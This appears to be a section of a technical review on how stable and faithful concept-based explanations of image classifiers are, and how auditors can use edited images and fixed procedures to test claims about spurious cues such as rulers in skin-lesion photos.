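### Studies that separated the sources

Dembinsky and colleagues note that the field has no standard evaluation protocol, but some recent studies have separated sources of variation for related kinds of explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues examined descriptions of dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models. One language model writes a description of an entry from example texts, and another scores how well it predicts when the entry is active. The researchers varied the text collection, the random draw of examples,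 the model that writes the description and the wording, and compared three types of autoencoder.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between entries:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

A value near 1 means that each entry keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that the score reveals almost nothing about the entry. For the smaller language model, two of the four scoring methods gave these results:

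| What changed | ICC, predicting activity word by word | ICC, recognising texts that activate the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The average scores barely showed this. Across the four text collections, the mean for the second method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, even though the scores of individual entries changed so much that their ICC was only 0.15. The descriptions also remained similar by automatic measures of meaning, so comparing their wording would not have revealed the problem.

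Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that procedural choices together caused more variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every scoring method and both language models. Each source's exact share is less certain, because their design was only partly crossed and some percentages in the main text differ from the full table in the appendix. A low ICC across text collections can reflect a real difference, since an entry that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were unreliable even between two collections of general web text.

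They recommend repeating at least the random draw, and treating results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top-ranked entries is less than twice the chance level. The second limit is lenient. With 250 entries, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 entries on average, so two lists that share one entry would pass. An explanation that lists five concepts from a large vocabulary needs a stricter limit.

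Hwang and colleagues compared two sources of disagreement on tabular data, retraining the model and redrawing the explainer's background sample. Redrawing the sample generally caused more disagreement on datasets of about 45,000 rows, while retraining generally caused more on datasets of under 1,000. In one example, two explanations of the same loan refusal by the same model shared none of their top three features. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made a similar comparison with five seeds for each source and found that retraining caused most of the variation in explanations of predictions about students. These results don't support a general rule about which source is largest. Only variation caused by the explainer counts as instability here.

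### ConceptSMILE: repeated runs on retinal photos

*ConceptSMILE* (July 2026) is an applied case that uses 40 retinal photos, ten from each of four public collections, and a fixed set of three named visual concepts. These are lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concepts come from two systems, or pathways. MedSAM outlines the structures, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answers a fixed prompt about them.

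For each photo, the method divides the image into about seven regions and blacks out different combinations of them, 50 in all. It records how each concept's response changes, then fits a model that predicts the change from the blacked-out regions, giving more weight to altered images that remain close to the original. To measure consistency, the researchers repeated the analysis on unchanged photos and computed the standard deviation of each concept's importance. These are the results for their final configuration, in thousandths:

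| Collection | MedSAM: lesions | MedSAM: vessels | MedSAM: optic disc | Qwen: lesions | Qwen: vessels | Qwen: optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | 9.4 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| APTOS | 1.0 or less | 4.9 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| ODIR5K | 7.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 or less | 6.0 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| IDRiD | 1.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Two entries are upper limits because the published standard deviations don't match the published variances. With MedSAM, lesions vary least on APTOS and most on HRF. With Qwen, the optic disc varies least on HRF and APTOS but most on the other two datasets.

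The results also depend on how the method measures the distance between the original photo and its altered copies. On IDRiD, switching between the two measures tested reduced the standard deviation for MedSAM's optic disc from 17.9 to 2.5 thousandths and raised it for vessels from 2.8 to 9.8. Which concept seemed more trustworthy therefore depended on the measure, and a test with only one would not have shown this.

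MedSAM's lesion explanations on APTOS were the most repeatable, with hardly any variation, but the regions they marked as important matched the true lesion areas with an AUC of only 0.26, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding a date to the photo also changed the explanations considerably, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.50.

The design limits what these figures can establish:

- **The concepts can't change.** Every run uses the same three, so the test measures changes in their importance and can't detect one name replacing another.
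- **The number of repeated runs is missing.** Without it, nobody can calculate the error of the standard deviations. The paper also doesn't list the average importance of each concept, so it is unclear whether a variation of 0.01 could change their order.
- **The random part is small.** Seven regions allow only 127 combinations once the fully black image is excluded. If each run draws 50 of them afresh, two runs share about 20 by chance. Using all 127 would remove this source of variation altogether.
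- **There is no diagnosis to explain.** The method tests how MedSAM and Qwen respond to parts of the image, and doesn't examine which concepts led a classifier to a decision.

The researchers acknowledge that 40 photos and three concepts amount to a proof of concept, and that no clinicians checked whether the explanations were useful.

### A scale for explanations written by multimodal models

Multimodal language models can classify a photo and write down the visual features that support the answer. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* proposed a reproducibility scale for such explanations in May 2026, based on how much the named features overlap across identical runs:

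| Overlap | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | not reproducible |
| 1–33% | weakly reproducible |
| 34–66% | moderately reproducible |
| 67–99% | strongly reproducible |
| 100% | perfectly reproducible |

The researchers did not evaluate it, because they ran each combination of model, task and explanation format only once.

The scale would first need a more exact definition. If two lists of five features have two in common, their overlap is "moderate" when measured as the share of each list (40%) but "weak" when measured as Jaccard overlap (25%). The scale also has no rule for deciding whether "pointed petals" and "sharp petal tips" are the same feature.

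Repeating identical runs may be too easy a test of stability. The study set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness by making them choose the most probable next word. A model could then repeat its explanation word for word and still name different features when given different example photos. A crossed test would vary the example photos, the prompt wording and the order of the possible classes, and repeat each combination at the temperature users will have.

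*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured a related kind of agreement in tasks without images. The top three features that different language models cited for their decisions had an average overlap of 0.729 when the models monitored prompts and 0.676 when they recommended advisors. Both figures would count as "strongly reproducible", but they compare different models, so they don't show whether any one model would cite the same features again.

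Access to a model can also be an obstacle. *ConceptSMILE* had to leave out Google's Gemini because the study's many queries with slightly altered retinal photos appeared to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions. Anyone planning hundreds of repeated runs on a commercial model should get permission first.

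## What unstable explanations can and cannot show in a model audit

A crossed test measures how much the named concepts vary and shows which choices cause the variation. But an auditor needs to know about the classifier itself, such as whether it relies on rulers in the images when it diagnoses skin cancer.

### What disagreement proves

Two explanations of the same photo can differ and both be true. One may name "bed" and the other "furniture", or both may name "bed" while one adds "lamp" and the other adds "curtain". A top-five list leaves out lower-ranked concepts, so the classifier may still use a concept that isn't listed. Two such lists contradict each other only if they lead to different expectations about some photo, such as how removing the lamp would change the score.

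Disagreement proves more when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose every run estimates the same quantity, the sensitivity to "striped" that a photo would have with unlimited reference images. If 60% of the runs give a positive sign and 40% a negative one, at least 40% must be wrong, because the true value has only one sign. For any question of this kind, if a share $p$ of the runs answers yes,

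$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \min(p,\,1-p).$$

The bound doesn't hold if the runs use different pictures of stripes. Each run then estimates a different quantity, so two runs can give opposite signs that are each correct for that run's vector.

Instability can discredit an explanation, but agreement between runs doesn't show that it is correct, because agreement puts no upper limit on error. When all the runs answer yes, the lower bound on error is zero, but they could all be wrong, as with a procedure that always names "bed" or with the repeatable but inaccurate lesion explanations in *ConceptSMILE*.

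### A separate test of faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), start from the idea that a faithful explanation should let a reader work out the classifier's output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), does this with a simple sum. For class $i$, it multiplies the amount of each discovered concept in the photo, $c_{ik}(x)$, by the concept's importance for that class, $\alpha_{ik}$, and adds the results:

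$$\hat y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}(x).$$

The final layer of a typical classifier also computes its scores as a weighted sum, so SURF has nothing to train. It converts the real and the reconstructed scores into probabilities, $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$, and compares them across all classes and all images in a test set $V$:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i| .$$

An error of 0 means a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. If the network gives "chair" 0.9 and "lamp" 0.1, and the explanation leads to 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 0.2. SURF also reports the average error in the raw scores, because converting them to probabilities can hide mistakes about unlikely classes.

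Many earlier evaluations delete the most important concepts and treat a steep drop in the class score as a sign that the explanation is faithful. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting its pixels grey or setting its amount to zero may disturb other concepts and can produce an input unlike any in the training data, on which the network behaves unpredictably.

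Two other discovery methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, came with measures that do reconstruct the output. ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the original network, while ConceptSHAP trains a small extra network to do the rebuilding. Neither uses the importances shown to the reader. Kumar and Ahuja compared the three approaches on explanations whose quality they knew in advance, using a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects. The table shows the error in the probabilities under each approach:

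| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final layer's own weights (perfect) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| The same concept vectors with random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random vectors and random importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's measure scored the fully random explanation above the perfect one. Only SURF ranked all three explanations correctly.

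Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, on the object classifier and two other networks, one that detects facial attributes and one that estimates age. Dashes mark combinations they did not test, mostly because the method didn't fit the task or network.

| Method | Error, objects | Same top class, objects | Rank correlation of class scores, objects | Accuracy, facial attributes | Average error, age |
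|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 50.7% | 32.6 years |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 | 76.1% | – |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 | 51.0% | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 | 81.9% | 3.67 years |

They conclude that none of the seven explanations is faithful. Even the best, the sparse autoencoder, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP scored about the same as the fully random explanation.

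The verdict on CRAFT is somewhat harsh, because its Sobol indices are shares of variance and weren't designed to be multiplied by concept amounts and added up. The wrong scale alone can cause a large error. With random importances, for example, the true concept vectors had an error of 0.862, even though they still picked the right class for 97.5% of images. But CRAFT's rank correlation was also low, and a wrong overall scale can't explain that. Whether or not scale caused the error, a reader who added up the concepts would get the wrong result.

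Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to finding concepts from images of a single class, as most of these methods do. Those concepts describe images of other classes badly. Adding more concepts doesn't reliably reduce the error. Only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions instead of one, kept improving as concepts were added, though their gains soon levelled off.

SURF covers only a network's final layer, and it doesn't test stability or whether the names are right. Sparse autoencoders did best on SURF, but Fel and colleagues found them less stable than factorisation, the technique behind ICE and CRAFT. The two studies used different networks and settings, so they don't prove a trade-off, but they show why an auditor shouldn't choose a method for its stability alone.

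### FaCT: concepts inside the classifier

*FaCT* makes the classifier compute its scores from the discovered concepts, so nothing has to be reconstructed afterwards. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained network and passes only the autoencoder's output to the later layers. Those layers are of a type called B-cos. For any given input, a B-cos layer multiplies the input by a matrix that depends on that input and adds no constant. Several such layers in a row also amount to a single matrix, so the score $L_c$ of class $c$ splits exactly into one contribution per concept:

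$$L_c=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^{\,c}_{ijk}(U)\,U_{ijk}\Big),$$

where $U_{ijk}$ is the amount of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$. In one photo, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The loss of accuracy on ImageNet was under 3%. In a study with 38 volunteers, *FaCT*'s concepts also got higher ratings for interpretability than the network's own channels.

The method is useful for explaining mistakes. When the network misclassified a basketball photo as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys, shirts and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes. This overlap is a plausible reason for the error that neither class's heatmap revealed.

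The sums are exact, but a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. The matrix $\tilde W$ depends on all the concepts present, so deleting yellow could lower the score by more or less than 4.3%. In deletion tests, the contributions identified influential concepts better than Sobol indices did, although Kumar and Ahuja would distrust such tests.

The concept names are still unreliable. *FaCT* can use CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method, to match each concept with an English word. Even after the researchers chose the best of three suggested words, the concept for limbs was named "flexible" and the one for shirts was named "rugby".

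*FaCT* also explains only the network it modifies. An auditor examining a hospital's existing classifier can't replace it with a different network and report on that instead.

### "The model uses concept X"

To support this claim, a concept's selection frequency should stay high across different probe images, concept lists and seeds that the auditor could justify before seeing any results. This consistency makes it unlikely that one unusual sample produced the finding, but a shared error could still affect every run.

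One such error is a concept vector that represents a concept's typical setting instead of the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained vectors without examples of their concepts, and these resembled the ordinary vectors (cosine similarity 0.62) more than the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, resembled each other (0.44). A vector called "ruler" might therefore mostly represent the kind of photo in which doctors place rulers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that people rarely question a vector trained for a named concept but often examine discovered concepts closely, because these come without names.

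The second requirement is therefore to add, remove or change X in the image without changing anything else. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces two collections for such tests, synCUB and synCOCO. Each contains pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, so auditors can check whether a discovered concept responds to the attribute it supposedly represents. Dictionaries with more concepts sometimes did worse on this test.

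An auditor should record the class score as well as the concept's value, because the two can change independently:

| After removing X from the photo | Class score changes | Class score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The value of concept "X" changes | supports the claim | the name fits, but X doesn't affect this prediction |
| The value of concept "X" stays the same | X matters, but the concept has the wrong name | no support for the claim |

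With edited images, as with deletion tests, the classifier may react to the edit itself rather than to the removal of X. A control edit of similar size that leaves X in place helps separate the two effects.

### "The model does not use concept X"

The claim that a classifier doesn't use concept X is much harder to support. X may be missing from the concept list, too rare in the probe images to get a weight, or ranked just below the cut-off. The concept vector may detect X poorly, or the classifier may encode X in a way that no single direction captures. U-ACE's intervals don't help with a concept that isn't on the list.

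An auditor can make a more limited claim by editing images. If adding X to $n$ photos changes none of the predictions, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar photos that would change is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

With 100 photos, the limit is 3%, so the auditor could report that adding this kind of ruler to this kind of photo changes fewer than 3% of predictions. That is more useful than "the model does not use rulers", and it tells readers which rulers and photos the test covered. The auditor should also report the changes in the class score, because a ruler could raise the score in every photo without changing any prediction.

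### "Model A relies on X more than model B"

A comparison needs the same concept list, images and seeds for both models. Otherwise, the difference could come from the procedure. Sharing the random draws also removes some noise. If the weight of X has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs in both models and correlation $\rho$ between them, the average difference over $M$ paired runs has a standard error of

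$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{M}} .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\sigma$ is 0.3, $M$ is 10 and the models differ by 0.2. With separate draws, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard error is 0.13, so the difference could easily be noise. If shared draws raise $\rho$ to 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the difference is clear. A shared seed helps only if it selects the same images for both models. It does not match the concepts discovered in two separate dictionaries.

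Even a clear difference in weights may not mean that two models rely on a concept differently. If model B's class scores are twice model A's, the two models always predict the same class, but every weight in a linear fit to the scores is twice as large for B. Dividing each model's weights by the standard deviation of its scores removes this effect. The auditor can also give both models the same edited images and count how many of each model's predictions change.

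The concept must also mean the same thing in both models. Comparing the weights of "yellow wing" in two bird classifiers would be pointless if their training labels had tied that name to different parts of the bird.

### A ruler in 6 of 10 runs

In a hypothetical audit, a classifier assigns the label "melanoma" to a photo of a skin lesion with a ruler beside it. The auditor computes ten explanations, each listing the top five of 40 concepts. "Ruler" appears in six of the ten explanations.

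For a small number of runs, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true selection frequency. With an observed frequency $\hat p$ in $M$ runs and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2M}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M}+\dfrac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{M}} .$$

If "ruler" appears in six of ten runs, the interval for its rate of appearance is about 0.31 to 0.83, so the auditor can't tell whether it would appear in most runs. The result is still well above chance. If each run picked five of the 40 concepts at random, "ruler" would appear in 12.5% of runs, and the probability of six or more appearances in ten runs would be about 1 in 2,000.

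The auditor may report the count, the interval, the chance level and the choices that varied between runs, and may call rulers a suspected cue. The result does not justify any of these statements:

- "The classifier relies on rulers." No one has changed a ruler and observed the prediction.
- "There is a 60% chance that the classifier relies on rulers." The 60% describes how often the procedure lists the concept.
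- "The classifier does not rely on rulers, because four explanations omit them." The ruler may have ranked sixth in those four.

More runs would not show whether the model relies on rulers. If "ruler" appeared in 60 of 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 0.50–0.69, but it would still only measure how often the explanation procedure names "ruler". Checking which six of the ten runs named "ruler" is more useful. Suppose five runs used probe images from one hospital and five used images from another, and "ruler" appeared in all five of the first group but only one of the second. If the hospital made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The split may arise because the second hospital has few photos with rulers.

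Next, the auditor edits the photo to remove the ruler, once by cropping, once by covering it with a plain strip and once by filling the area with skin texture. If the predicted probability of melanoma falls from 0.81 to between 0.44 and 0.48 each time, and similar edits elsewhere in the photo barely change it, the ruler contributed to this prediction. If the three methods give very different results, the classifier is probably reacting to the edits themselves.

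The auditor can test whether the problem is general by adding a ruler, without covering the lesion, to 200 photos that have no ruler and that the classifier does not label melanoma. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) calls the share of photos that switch to the suspected class the "spurious score". Suppose 46 photos switch to melanoma with the ruler, 8 switch with a blank strip of the same size, and 6 of these photos switch with both. The ruler's markings then raise the share that switches by 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 25. The auditor can now report that adding a ruler makes this classifier more likely to diagnose melanoma in photos of this kind.

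### Do these explanations reveal spurious cues?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the class in the training data without any meaningful connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. To test whether explanations reveal such cues, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on them. In datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos, they added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They classified a network as spurious if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

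TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they left the cue off the list, the scores of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. This evidence is limited because a test on a small number of concept scores would miss small differences, but the result is what one would expect if an explanation can only name the concepts on its list.

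The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the spurious classifier:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (a heatmap) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

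Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible cues rejected the classifier. Explanations made the others more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon argued that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. But both studies compare explanations of spurious and normal networks, and an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the classifier. Someone who sees only the spurious network's explanations may not recognise the problem, even if they differ detectably from the normal network's.

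More recent work has found cues in networks that nobody had deliberately corrupted. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined a skin-lesion classifier and found a neuron for the measurement scale bar, which the network used slightly more for melanoma. The classifier also relied strongly on blue band-aids and red skin for the category "other". The researchers had listed possible artefacts from earlier studies, including rulers and band-aids, so this fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that knowing what to look for helps.

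The method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) needs no such list. It first finds the internal concept that most influences a class, then measures which other concepts are active with it in images of that class. A concept counts as spurious if the network relies on it but would rarely see it with the class in an unbiased setting. In an ImageNet classifier, the method found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had also identified. These two examples don't show how many spurious cues the method misses or how many of its other suggestions are wrong.

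Some methods judge whether a concept is spurious by its name, which works if the name is accurate. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users or the language model GPT-3.5 flag spurious concepts, and the classifier then learns not to use them. GPT-3.5's instructions define a spurious concept as one that isn't a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of dataset bias. A reviewer following that definition would approve "yellow wing" even if the classifier were responding to the background.

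### Unstable explanations as leads

An unstable explanation can still be a good source of hypotheses, because the auditor uses a different test to check each one. Following a false lead means making one unnecessary set of edited images, while overlooking a real cue could lead to a missed cancer. In some skin image collections, for example, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, and a network that learns this association may classify a melanoma with a band-aid as benign.

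Instability can even help at this stage. A cue that appears in a share $p$ of runs appears at least once in $M$ runs with probability

$$1-(1-p)^M .$$

A concept with a selection frequency of 0.2 has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent runs. An auditor looking for leads should therefore collect every concept that appears in any run, even though a single appearance is very weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

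The longer list makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor tests 30 concepts and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, one or two false alarms are likely even if the classifier uses none of the concepts. The auditor can limit this risk by using a stricter threshold for each test, such as 0.05/30, and fresh images for the final test.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure of this kind. Experts review unusual images or concepts and decide which are artefacts. The researchers then train a concept vector for each artefact, rank all the images by how strongly they match it and ask people to check the highest-ranked ones. They use the corrected labels to improve the vector, then repeat the cycle. Finally, they retrain the classifier to ignore the artefact and test it again. They report identifying and reducing both real and deliberately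 added biases in four medical datasets, covering skin photos, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

The initial explanation doesn't have to be stable to be useful in an audit, since experts and new tests check every lead. But checking can't recover a cue that the explanation leaves out, and Pahde and colleagues warn that factorisation may produce no direction for a given artefact.

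### Selective reporting

A company can also use this instability to hide a problem. If "ruler" appears in 60% of runs, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of ten runs will leave it out. Even if "ruler" appears in 90% of runs, the chance is 65%. The company can then present only that explanation, and anyone who repeats the run with the same seed will get the same result.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies cherry-picking in explanations of how a person's data would have to change to reverse a decision. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she needs a higher income and two more years of work. It withholds another valid explanation, that it would have accepted her if she were a man. The bank claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her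 the second one. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the criterion the provider set. But a provider can look at all the explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the one it likes.

In one simulation, a provider secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status while claiming to minimise the number of changes. An auditor who checked ten people found nothing wrong, but checking 100 revealed eight whose explanations were worse than the best available. Comparing averages was less useful, because the restricted explanations involved fewer changes than the unrestricted ones in 25 of 100 pairs of runs. A provider who hides something can therefore look better than an honest one.

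These experiments used tables of personal data, so the exact figures won't carry over to images, but the underlying problem will. Concept-based explanations offer even more choices to exploit. Leaving "ruler" off the concept list shifts its weight to a concept that usually appears with rulers, perhaps "large lesion", which sounds medically sensible. Someone could also exploit the choice of non-concept reference images. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed that concept vectors can be manipulated to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, and they warn that the choice of these images is rather arbitrary.

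Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixed procedures and reproducible results offer better protection than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For concept-based explanations, that suggests the following rules:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company submits the concept list, probe images and reference images before the first official run | removing "ruler" after it ranks high | a list that omits rulers from the start |
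| The auditor may add concepts and images | omitting a cue that the auditor suspects | cues that nobody suspects |
| Both sides agree on the number of runs and the ranking rule, the auditor picks the seeds, and the report includes every run | showing only the runs without "ruler" | private trial runs before the submission |
| The company releases the code and settings and gives the auditor access to the model | hidden steps in the reported runs | runs that the company never disclosed |

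Releasing the code is the most familiar of these rules. By itself, it shows only that the company's procedure can produce the published explanation, and the company may still have generated other explanations before choosing that one. Letting the auditor pick the seeds takes little effort and makes private trial runs less useful, because the company can no longer choose a seed that gives a favorable result. It could still use those runs to find a list or a set of images on which "ruler" rarely appears, so it matters more that the auditor can change the list and the images.

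Even strict rules are no substitute for testing the classifier directly. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair to an auditor who relies on explanations produced after the predictions, even when those predictions are public. An auditor who adds rulers to photos and records the predictions doesn't depend on the company's explanation, although the company's choice of concepts may still influence which cues the auditor thinks to test.
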